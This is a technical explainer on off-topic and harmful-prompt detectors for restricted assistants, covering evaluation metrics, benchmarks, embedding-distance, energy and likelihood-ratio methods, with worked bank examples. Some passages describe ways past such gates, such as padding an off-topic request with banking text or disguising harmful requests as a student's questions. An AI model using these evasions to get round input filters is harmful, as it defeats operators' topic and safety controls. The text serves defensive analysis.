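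A harder test holds out intents that resemble the permitted ones. A RoBERTa classifier was trained on five examples of each permitted intent and declined a query when its confidence fell below a threshold. In the banking domain, it caught 97.0% of general out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of out-of-scope banking queries. Its accuracy on permitted queries was 83.8% in both cases.

On the larger Banking77 set, the share caught fell from 93.9% to 83.1%, and accuracy on permitted queries fell from 62.1% to 43.0%. A permitted query counts as wrong here if the classifier declines it or assigns it to the wrong intent. Accuracy can fall even when the share caught doesn't. ALBERT, a weaker model, caught about 86% of same-domain banking queries and 85% of general ones, but its accuracy on permitted queries was 54.1% in the same-domain test and 63.1% in the general one.

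These figures may overstate how well the classifiers would work in service, because Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test using labelled out-of-scope examples of the same kind. A bank has to use one threshold for every query it receives. On the other hand, five training examples per intent is very few. Training on all the available examples improved the confidence scores, but the classifier still confused particular pairs of intents, such as a bill's due date and its amount. Shared keywords only partly explain the confusion. After the researchers masked the five words that the two bill intents had most in common, the classifier was still 84% confident that one question about a due date was a request for a balance.

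### AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 on one ranking

We can add four ordinary requests to the invented scores from the bank example, where a higher score means a message looks less like the bank's examples.

| Score | Message | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Plain coding request | Off-topic |
| 0.45 | Toddler and the drain | Permitted |
| 0.40 | Index fund | Off-topic |
| 0.35 | Disguised coding request | Off-topic |
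| 0.20 | Pending payment | Permitted |
| 0.15 | Change of PIN | Permitted |
| 0.10 | Lost debit card | Permitted |
| 0.05 | Account balance | Permitted |

AUROC compares every off-topic message with every permitted one. Three off-topic and five permitted messages make 15 pairs, and the off-topic message has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87.

With off-topic as the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of permitted requests that the gate declines when its threshold is set to catch 95% of off-topic ones. With only three off-topic messages, the gate has to catch all three to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.35. At that threshold it also declines the toddler message, one of five permitted requests, so FPR@95 is 20%.

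AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of off-topic messages that the gate catches, and precision is the share of its refusals that are right. One common way to compute AUPR is to move down the ranking and average the precision at each off-topic message. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81.

So far, off-topic messages have been the positive class. Many papers make permitted messages the positive class instead, which changes two of the three metrics. AUROC stays at 0.87, but AUPR rises to 0.94. FPR@95 becomes the share of off-topic messages that the gate accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of permitted ones. To accept all five permitted messages, the gate must also accept the index fund message and the disguised request, so FPR@95 rises from 20% to 67% even though the ranking is the same.

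The difference is just as large in published results. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) reports one detector on ROSTD both ways. Its AUPR is 58.6% and its FPR@95 is 38.0% with off-topic as the positive class, compared with 94.8% and 75.4% with permitted as the positive class. Arora and colleagues treat out-of-distribution inputs as positive, while Uppaal and colleagues and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) treat them as negative for FPR@95. Gangal and colleagues describe FPR@95 as the share of flagged inputs that are permitted, which would be one in four here. Readers who compare FPR@95 across papers have to check how each one defines it.

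### How many refusals are right

Suppose the bank receives ten copies of each permitted message in the table and still one of each off-topic message. AUROC and FPR@95 don't change, because both are calculated from rates within each group. AUPR, with off-topic as positive, falls from 0.81 to 0.47, because ten copies of the permitted message about a toddler now rank above the off-topic message about an index fund. Real traffic is often far more imbalanced than this. Gangal and colleagues mistakenly describe AUPR as insensitive to class imbalance and AUROC as sensitive to it.

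Take 10,000 messages, of which 2%, or 200, are off-topic. A gate catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly declines 5% of the rest. It stops 190 off-topic messages and 490 permitted ones, so only 190 of its 680 refusals, or 28%, are right. In general, if π is the off-topic share of traffic, r the share of off-topic messages caught and f the share of permitted messages declined:

share of refusals that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

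A test set usually makes the same gate look much better, because researchers include many off-topic items. CLINC150's test portion has 1,000 out-of-scope queries among 5,500. On that set, the gate would stop 950 off-topic queries and 225 permitted ones, so 81% of its refusals would be right. Zhang and colleagues tested banking with 1,000 general out-of-scope queries and 500 permitted ones. With that mix, 97% of the gate's refusals would be right. If only 2% of messages were off-topic, the gate could refuse no more than about 21 of the 9,800 permitted messages, a false refusal rate of 0.2%, for 90% of its refusals to be right.

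A detector with a high AUROC can still refuse many customers who send permitted messages. The best detectors that Talur and colleagues tested on CLINC150 with ten examples per intent reached an AUROC of about 0.96 and an FPR@95 of 18%. At those rates, the bank would decline about 1,770 permitted messages to stop 190 off-topic ones, so fewer than one in ten refusals would be correct.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Larson and colleagues consider wrongly declined queries "less problematic" than wrongly accepted ones, because the fallback reply invites the user to try again or explains what the system can do. This is reasonable if the user is asked to rephrase only once. But if a customer sends ten permitted messages and the gate wrongly declines 5% of them independently, there is a 40% chance of at least one refusal. And if the bank treats a refusal as a sign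 of abuse and blocks the user or passes the chat to a fraud team, the 28% matters more than the 5%, since most of the people it acts against will have done nothing wrong.

A bank can measure its own rates by labelling a sample of its traffic, but this takes a lot of work when off-topic requests are rare. If they make up 2% of traffic, someone has to read about 10,000 messages to find 200. The false refusal rate takes much less labelling to estimate, because almost any sample will contain enough permitted messages.

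### Which datasets are close to saturated

The far-OOD pairs are saturated, meaning that good methods score too close to the maximum for the pairs to distinguish between them. In Shaheen and Mendelson's 2026 results, the likelihood-ratio detector scored between 0.994 and 0.999 with 20 Newsgroups as the permitted topic and each of four other datasets as off-topic. Uppaal and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on most such pairs in 2023.

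ROSTD is close to saturated for a bank with plenty of labelled examples. Talur and colleagues cite a 2021 result of 0.998 AUROC for a detector whose classifier was trained on about 30,000 labelled requests. Their own best result with five examples per intent was 0.944. The methods Shaheen and Mendelson compared use no intent labels and scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

Scores on SNIPS are nearly as high, at 0.90 to 0.98 in the same 2026 comparison, but they are noisy, so a lead of one or two percentage points means little. SNIPS has only seven intents, and the result depends on which two the researcher holds out. With five examples per intent, the AUROC of Talur and colleagues' detectors had a standard deviation of 3 to 9 percentage points across different held-out intents and training samples. Gangal and colleagues also point out that the standard test set has only 700 queries.

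Scores on CLINC150 still vary between methods. In 2019, no system caught more than 66% of out-of-scope queries, although the best classifiers assigned about 97% of permitted queries to the right intent. In 2026, the detectors that Shaheen and Mendelson tested scored between 0.74 and 0.87. Talur and colleagues reached 0.96 with ten labelled examples per intent, so labels seem to help a great deal when the scope is 150 unrelated tasks.

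Banking77 with held-out intents looks the furthest from saturation, but its low scores partly reflect the makeup of the test set. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.36 to 0.43 on its out-of-distribution queries, against 0.76 to 0.78 on SNIPS. These queries are an equal mix of held-out intents, queries from another dataset and random gibberish, and together they number about as many as the queries for one of the larger permitted intents. That is only a few per cent of the test set on Banking77, which has dozens of permitted intents, but a much larger share on SNIPS. This difference accounts for part of the gap in F1, regardless of how hard the subjects are to tell apart. Even the gate in the 2% example, which catches 95% of off-topic messages and wrongly declines 5% of permitted ones, would have an F1 of only 0.43.

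Differences in set-up make many other recent scores hard to compare. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) treats a quarter, half or three-quarters of the intents as permitted in CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, a set of short programming questions. It reports gains of 8 to 20% in F1 on out-of-scope queries over earlier methods, so earlier scores on these tests left room for improvement. But it adds CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, including Banking77's, so a better Banking77 score could come from catching more banking questions that are close to the permitted intents or more unrelated questions, such as those about sports teams.

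Papers that report results on CLINC150 don't always use the same test. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier papers dropped the dataset's out-of-scope queries. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) divides the dataset into training, validation and test portions in the ratio 6:1:3 instead of using the original division. Larson and colleagues had put all of a worker's permitted queries into the same portion, so that a system would not be tested on the phrasing of someone whose queries it had trained on. A random division removes that protection and would probably make the test easier.

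## Detectors that measure distance between embeddings

Several of the detectors in these tests turn each request into an embedding and measure its distance from the embeddings of permitted requests. They need no off-topic examples, so they are an obvious first choice for a bank that has little data besides its chat logs.

### From request to decision

The bank first chooses an encoder, a neural network that turns any text into an embedding of fixed length, often 768 or 1,024 numbers. The bank encodes its permitted examples once and stores the embeddings, so when a customer writes, the gate has to encode only the new message.

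The cheapest version needs no examples at all. The bank encodes a description of its scope, such as "questions about accounts, cards and payments", as a vector t. The gate then compares the request's vector z with t by cosine similarity:

cos(z, t) = (z · t) / (‖z‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gate declines requests whose similarity is too low. But a one-line description and a customer's complaint are very different kinds of text, and Chua and colleagues found that a plain cosine threshold performed much worse than classifiers that take both texts as input together.

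A cosine threshold is also only meaningful for a particular encoder. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found that the average similarity between pairs of banking queries was 0.999 with RoBERTa, whose embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, and 0.55 with the language model LLaMA-7B. A threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly every query with RoBERTa and decline many with LLaMA-7B.

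If the bank has examples, it can measure the distance to the k-th nearest one:

d(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored example, and all vectors are scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is therefore 2(1 − cosine similarity), so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine similarity give the same order. With k = 1, a single index-fund question left among the permitted examples is enough to let similar questions through, whereas k = 10 requires ten similar examples.

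Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of permitted examples pass, as Uppaal and colleagues do. A bank that had set aside 400 permitted requests would place the threshold so that the 20 most distant fall outside it. This keeps the false refusal rate at about 5% as long as customers keep writing as they did in the sample. The bank still wouldn't know how many off-topic requests will get in.

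### Mahalanobis distance and its relative version

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats every direction alike, although permitted requests may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the permitted requests were centred at (0, 0) with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. Mahalanobis distance counts in standard deviations:

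| Request at | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

The ranking reverses. If the first axis measured how chatty a message is and the second measured its subject, the Mahalanobis ranking would be the one the bank wants, but the axes are not guaranteed to line up this way.

With many dimensions and several permitted classes, such as accounts, cards and payments, the usual score is:

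MD(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the examples vary around their class averages in each direction and how those variations are correlated. This form omits the square root, so the two points above would score 2.25 and 9. A bank without class labels can use one average for all its examples.

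Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain why this often fails on near-OOD inputs. The score is a sum over all directions. In most of them, permitted and off-topic inputs look the same, and those terms can drown out the few that separate the two groups. In a simulation where only one dimension separated them, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83. Their remedy is to subtract a background term:

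RMD(z) = min over c of [MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)]

MD_c is the distance to class c, and MD₀ is the distance to a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to all the permitted examples, ignoring their labels. In the simulation, this relative distance separated the groups perfectly.

In an invented example, card questions are centred at (−2, 0) and account questions at (2, 0), in equal numbers, with a variance of 1 within each class along both axes. Without labels, the two classes together are centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

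| Request | Distance to nearest class | Distance to unlabelled whole | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account question in odd wording, at (2, 3) | 9 | 9.8 | −0.8 |
| Off-topic request, at (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the oddly worded account question as the more anomalous of the two, and relative distance corrects this. But relative distance ignores the second axis, so a message at (2, 30), unlike anything the bank has received, would also score −0.8. The method also needs labels, because with only one class the two distances it compares are equal and every request scores zero.

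The plain version is weak on images as well as text. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that it averaged an AUROC of 0.69 on near-OOD images, and that recalibrating the covariance raised this to 0.80.

### How fine-tuning changes the geometry

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa further (fine-tuned it) to sort permitted requests by intent, using no off-topic requests. They then scored requests by Mahalanobis distance in the new embeddings and, separately, by the classifier's confidence. The percentages below show how many permitted requests were declined when the threshold caught 95% of off-topic ones.

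| Dataset | AUROC, distance | AUROC, confidence | Declined, distance | Declined, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| ROSTD | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| SNIPS | 0.976 | 0.953 | 12.3% | 25.5% |

Distance-based detection performs best on every dataset, though the SNIPS figures vary widely depending on which intents are held out. The CLINC150 result used about 15,000 labelled queries, or 100 for each intent. Even so, if 2% of the bank's messages were off-topic, only about 22% of the messages refused by a gate with these error rates would be off-topic.

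The method works because fine-tuning gathers each intent into a tight cluster. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between a request and the centre of its own intent was 0.96, while the centres of different intents were on average at right angles to each other. The method's performance depends heavily on how good these clusters are. With an older type of network in place of RoBERTa, its AUROC on SNIPS was 0.871, compared with 0.937 for detection by confidence.

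Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved detection. Uppaal and colleagues found that it worsened detection whenever the off-topic texts came from a different dataset. In one of their tests, the permitted texts were newsgroup posts and the off-topic texts came from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts, RoBERTa accepted none of the off-topic texts without fine-tuning and 24.8% after the best of three kinds of fine-tuning. Detection got worse with more training. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

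Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all the newsgroup posts in one compact cluster, well away from other kinds of text. The centres of the newsgroup topics are only 1.5 degrees apart on average. One pass of fine-tuning moves them about 91 degrees apart, and the average angle between a post and the centre of its topic grows from 4 to 20 degrees. An unfamiliar text then tends to land between the clusters it most resembles, where it may be no further from a centre than a slightly unusual permitted post.

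The same spreading helps when permitted and off-topic texts come from one source. In the news collection, the model before fine-tuning placed the centres of different topics about 3 degrees apart, while the average article lay 9 degrees from the centre of its own topic. Differences between topics were smaller than the other differences between articles, so the low score of 0.550 for Mahalanobis distance is unsurprising. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.877.

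A bank, whose customers type all their requests into one chat window, is closer to the second case. Ren and colleagues measured how much training matters on CLINC150, where both kinds of query also share a source:

| Encoder (BERT) | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

A bank that has labelled examples but doesn't want to train an encoder can therefore get most of the improvement from the subtraction alone, though the subtraction adds nothing once the bank has fine-tuned the encoder.

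Larger models narrow the gap between near and far tests. Liu and colleagues permitted half of CLINC150's banking intents and treated the other half as off-topic. With thresholds set to accept 95% of permitted queries, a cosine detector without fine-tuning accepted 59% of off-topic queries on LLaMA-7B and 20% on LLaMA-65B. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B reduced its rate to 15%. They trained it to generate the intent's name instead of attaching a separate classifier, and found that detection deteriorated less this way as training continued. Newer encoders may well do better than these 2023 models, but accepting 15% of the banking queries that the policy excludes is still a high error rate.

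### A railway assistant with two cosine checks

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about three European railway specifications, one of them 701 pages long. For each question, it usually retrieves three passages from the specifications, and a language model writes an answer from them. Users who tried an early version asked for protection against out-of-domain questions and other improper use.

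The resulting gate has two stages. The first computes the cosine similarity between the question and each retrieved passage, and declines the question if the mean is below 0.3. The second compares the drafted answer with the same passages and withholds it if the mean is below 0.5. The first check is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the documents as its reference set, so the company did not have to collect permitted questions to build it. The second check can catch an off-topic answer to a question that passed the first.

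Taking the mean can penalise a narrow question. If one passage answers it exactly with a similarity of 0.6, and two unrelated passages score 0.1 each, the mean is 0.27 and the gate declines the question. This example is invented, but testers of the first release did report unnecessary refusals. The developers then added keyword search to the retriever and revised the model's instructions, and testers found that the refusal message worked better.

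As that history shows, a low score can mean either that the question is not about railways or that the retriever fetched the wrong passages, and the design doesn't separate the two. Russo and colleagues count this as a benefit because the gate also stops answers based on poor evidence. That helps users who need accurate answers, but an engineer who gets the refusal message can't tell whether to rephrase the question or give up. The case also provides little evidence about topic restriction itself. Russo and colleagues say they chose the thresholds after testing, but they report no rates of false refusal or false acceptance, and their testers rated answers to railway questions.

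### Trust The Typical

The most elaborate of these detectors is T3, which Ganguly and colleagues built to filter harmful prompts. It starts from about 40,000 safe prompts, mainly from the public instruction collections Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn every prompt into a vector.

T3 then draws a neighbourhood around each prompt. For a stored safe prompt, this is a ball that reaches its k-th nearest stored prompt. For a new prompt, it reaches the k-th nearest other new prompt in the same test batch. Four features describe how the two sets of neighbourhoods overlap:

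| Feature | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies inside any stored prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | How many stored prompts' balls it lies inside, scaled by k and the number of stored prompts |
| Recall | The share of stored prompts that lie inside its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any stored prompt lies inside its own ball, otherwise 0 |

Ganguly and colleagues compute four features from each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. They fit a density model to these numbers using only safe prompts, then score each new prompt by how unlikely its numbers are under that model. They tried a Gaussian mixture, which adds together several bell-shaped distributions, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data.

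The results range from near-perfect to chance. Each pair of figures covers the two density models.

| Test | Harmful side | Same source as the safe side? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, HR | Violations of workplace policy | No | 0.997–0.998 |
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | No | 0.989–0.994 |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | No | 0.958–0.968 |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts | Yes | 0.911–0.934 |
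| BeaverTails | Harmful prompts | No | 0.608–0.728 |
| XSTest | Unsafe questions in everyday English | No | 0.580–0.679 |
| HH-RLHF | Responses that human raters rejected | Yes | About 0.5 |

T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with as few as 1,000 safe examples, and checking text every 20 tokens during generation slowed the system by at most 6%.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but some of their figures don't fit that definition. In a test with 46 attack prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the attack prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. On OR-Bench, they report 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The figures are probably the share of harmful prompts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. If so,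 the 2.0% for OffensEval means that the detector accepted 2% of offensive tweets while refusing 5% of safe prompts. The OR-Bench figure would then not measure over-refusal, although Ganguly and colleagues use it for that purpose.

### Whether bad prompts are atypical

T3 is based on the premise that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model. This may be true of some attacks, but it isn't true of off-topic requests, because someone who asks a bank's assistant for a carbonara recipe has no reason to write strangely. To restrict topics, a bank would have to replace T3's general instructions with its own permitted requests, so that "typical" would mean typical of that bank's customers.

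The premise looks doubtful even for harmful prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tested plain Mahalanobis distance as a baseline, and it had an AUROC of 0.23 on XSTest and 0.25 on BeaverTails. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the detector usually ranked a harmful prompt as more typical than a safe one. A question that looks ordinary but has a harmful purpose can have an embedding close to those of ordinary questions.

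An apparent counterexample is that T3 detected the 46 attack prompts mentioned above with an AUROC of 0.98. But those prompts all came from HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, while the safe prompts came from Dolly, so T3 could have recognised HILL's style of rewriting.

This problem of source and style affects most of the high scores, including those from the toxicity tests, which compare instructions with tweets and online comments. Counting how many harmless tweets T3 flags would control for this, but the safe examples in these tests are all instructions. Results are mixed on the two tests whose safe and unsafe examples share a source. On HH-RLHF, where the paired responses are nearly identical and the "safe" ones contain profanity, T3 is no better than chance. On OR-Bench it still scores above 0.91, so it can't be relying on differences between datasets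 alone. Source and style probably account for part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.99, but the tests also differ in subject, so these scores don't show how large that part is.

T3's results also benefit from the test batch, because recall and coverage depend on how close a new prompt is to other new prompts. When thousands of offensive tweets arrive together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains few or no safe prompts. A lone recipe request among a bank's messages has no close neighbours, so its ball must extend to other customers' messages and will probably include many permitted examples. Using only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, raised FPR@95 from at most 2% to between 20% and 35%. A bank should expect results closer to the second range, or worse.

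The headline figures also make the comparison with simpler detectors look clearer than it is. Relative Mahalanobis distance needs classes, and the safe prompts have none, so Ganguly and colleagues used a random subset of the prompts as one class and the full set as the background. Those two distributions are nearly the same, so subtracting one distance from the other leaves mostly noise. The baseline's low scores on toxicity, between 0.56 and 0.65, are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works. T3 also performed worse with a larger encoder. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the one-class version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2% to 41%.

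Ganguly and colleagues discuss one case of real topic restriction, with mathematics problems as the permitted topic and philosophy, literature or cooking as the forbidden one. They say that nearly all methods, including simple ones, do extremely well on it. This is believable, and it suggests that a bank that only wants to block requests for recipes and poems doesn't need three encoders.

### Where distance misleads

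Shared vocabulary causes the most stubborn errors. Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because CLINC150 has a permitted intent for sending texts. It also accepted a question about an actress's age, which resembled the permitted question "how old are you?" Liu and colleagues saw RoBERTa take "what are my bills this month" for a question about a bank balance. LLaMA usually got such cases right, but it still failed on "what is the balance on my bills". In each case the words overlap almost completely, and the difference that matters to the policy is a single verb or noun. (Not every apparent error is the detector's fault. Podolskiy and colleagues traced some of the worst to wrong labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as off-topic although weather is a permitted intent.)

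Very short messages, such as "And the other one?", give the encoder too little information. The railway assistant uses a language model to rewrite each follow-up as a complete question, based on the conversation so far, before searching the documents. A gate could measure the rewritten question in the same way, but this would require an extra model call, and the rewriting might change what the user meant.

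A message that mixes permitted and off-topic requests can pass because one vector has to represent the whole text. Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant to freeze a card and write a birthday poem. If the two requests have embeddings at right angles and the encoder represents the message by their average, its cosine similarity to the card request is 0.71, well above the threshold many detectors would use. If the customer writes three sentences about the card for every one about the poem, the similarity rises to 0.95. Real encoders don't average so neatly, but banking text still raises the similarity, and users can exploit this by adding it to any request. Scoring each sentence separately would catch the poem request, but it would also produce more fragments too short to judge.

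Style can affect the distance between embeddings more than subject does, as it did among the news articles. An encoder that hasn't learned which differences matter to the bank may well place a neatly phrased question about index funds closer to the stored examples than it places the message about the toddler and the drain. Fine-tuning on permitted intents helps only to the extent that the features that separate those intents also separate savings accounts from index funds.

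Distance detectors can reject permitted requests that are rare, because few stored examples lie near them. Suppose the bank stores 2,000 examples and only three are about closing the account of a parent who has died. With k = 10, the tenth-nearest example to a new request of this kind must be about something else, so the distance will be large and the gate may reject the request. Setting k to 3 would fix this, but three off-topic questions about index funds in the logs would then be enough for the gate to admit all similar questions.

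Mahalanobis distance is hard to estimate from small samples. With one example per class, each example is its own class average, so there is no variation to estimate, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the AUROC fell to exactly 0.5. Cosine distance still scored 0.905 on the banking intents. Even 300 examples are too few to estimate the covariance of a 1,024-number embedding directly, because they show no variation in more than 700 directions and the matrix therefore has no inverse. The bank would need to simplify the matrix or use nearest neighbours instead.

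The easiest way to cover rare requests is to write examples by hand. Comparing the logs with the bank's policy and list of services shows which permitted requests are missing, and a dozen invented messages about bereavement would give the next customer's message on that subject enough neighbours to be accepted.

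## Detectors that use a model's likelihoods and internal activations

A distance detector uses only a model's embedding of a request, but other numbers the model computes can also serve as scores. Some detectors that use these numbers need no class labels, and one has a mathematical guarantee, but most need more access to the model than a distance detector does.

### Softmax confidence and energy

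The oldest of these scores is a classifier's confidence. A classifier that sorts a bank's requests into accounts, cards and payments first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed scoring each input by the largest of these probabilities and rejecting inputs with low scores. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, and its scores separated posts on those subjects from posts on the other five with an AUROC of 0.75. On two collections of Reuters news stories, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.95.

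They also warned that the probability is misleading when read as a direct measure of confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier assigned random noise to a digit with an average probability of 91%. The exponential turns a modest lead in one logit into near-certainty, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier can't indicate that none of its classes fits.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with a score called energy:

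E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Negative energy is close to the largest logit, so it depends on how high the logits are overall. Softmax discards that information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Three invented bank messages show the difference:

| Message | Logits (accounts, cards, payments) | Confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost debit card | 2, 8, 1 | 0.997 | 8.0 |
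| Card payment taken from the wrong account | 5, 5, 5 | 0.333 | 6.1 |
| Index fund | 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | 3.0 |

Confidence is lowest for the second message, which is permitted but concerns all three subjects. Energy ranks the three messages correctly. Liu, Owens and colleagues report a real case in which an image classifier was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about one from an unknown dataset, while the images' negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

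With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, using energy instead of softmax reduced the share of unknown images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six sets. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) also found energy better than softmax at detecting off-topic requests to dialogue systems.

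The "wrong question" objection of Li and colleagues applies to energy as well as to confidence. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. An index-fund question could still get the logits 8, 2 and 1, and neither score would flag it.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested confidence and energy scores on a larger language model, LLaMA-7B, using CLINC150's banking queries, and both did worse than cosine distance. Without fine-tuning, confidence and energy each had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.89 for cosine distance. The two scores used the probabilities of the first token of each intent's name, and a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce those names. Fine-tuning on labelled queries raised the AUROC to 0.94 for confidence, 0.93 for energy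 and 0.96 for cosine distance.

### The ratio between two language models

A bank without labels can use a language model's likelihood instead. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the text. The bank could fine-tune a model on permitted requests and decline any request with a low likelihood.

Likelihood can fail badly as a detection score because every additional token makes the product of probabilities smaller. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used it to separate newsgroup posts, the permitted texts, from film-review sentences in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.008. The review sentences are much shorter, so they nearly always had a higher likelihood than the posts and were ranked as more likely to be permitted.

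Their alternative compares the original model with a copy fine-tuned on permitted text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A high ratio means that fine-tuning made the text less likely relative to the original model, which suggests that it is off-topic. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, as in this invented example:

| Message | log p_base | log p_tuned | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
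| "Write a poem about rain" | −22 | −27 | 5 |
| "toddler posted my plastic down a drain, what now" | −58 | −50 | −8 |

The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone would make the toddler message look far more anomalous than the poem request. But the toddler message's length and odd wording lower its likelihood by similar amounts before and after fine-tuning, so most of their effect cancels when the two likelihoods are compared. The remaining difference reflects what fine-tuning changed, including style as well as subject. If the bank's customers write short, informal messages, fine-tuning also raises the likelihood of a short, informal message about index funds.

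In the ratio test described earlier, the base model is the proxy for off-topic requests. This assumes that off-topic requests look like ordinary language, which is more accurate for recipes and poems than for deliberately garbled text. On SMS messages, where spammers often misspell words to evade filters, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for likelihood alone. Fine-tuning the proxy on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1.000.

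With Llama 2 7B, the ratio scored 1.000 on far-OOD pairs such as newsgroup posts against film reviews, 0.994 on ROSTD and 0.993 on SNIPS. On CLINC150 it scored 0.917, well below the 0.982 of Podolskiy and colleagues' distance detector, which uses the intent labels. A 13-billion-parameter model did no better, at 0.915.

Results were much worse when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used existing specialist models, fine-tuned by others for mathematics or law, to detect questions from other fields. They tried applying the ratio to the question, to the model's answer, and to the answer given the question. The table shows some of the AUROCs for 7-billion-parameter models:

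| Permitted questions | Off-topic questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | General reading (SQuAD) | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.688 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Yes-or-no facts (BoolQ) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Case law (CaseHOLD) | General reading (SQuAD) | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Case law (CaseHOLD) | Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

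Scoring the answer can help because a narrowly trained model often responds strangely to off-topic questions. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50, and answered "30".

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures in the question column to short, uninformative questions. But a score with no information would have an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.112, so the off-topic questions must have looked more permitted than the on-topic ones. Length may be the cause, because even the ratio accumulates small differences over every token. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customers' requests is closer to the CLINC150 experiment than to these, but it should still test the ratio on short messages before relying on it.

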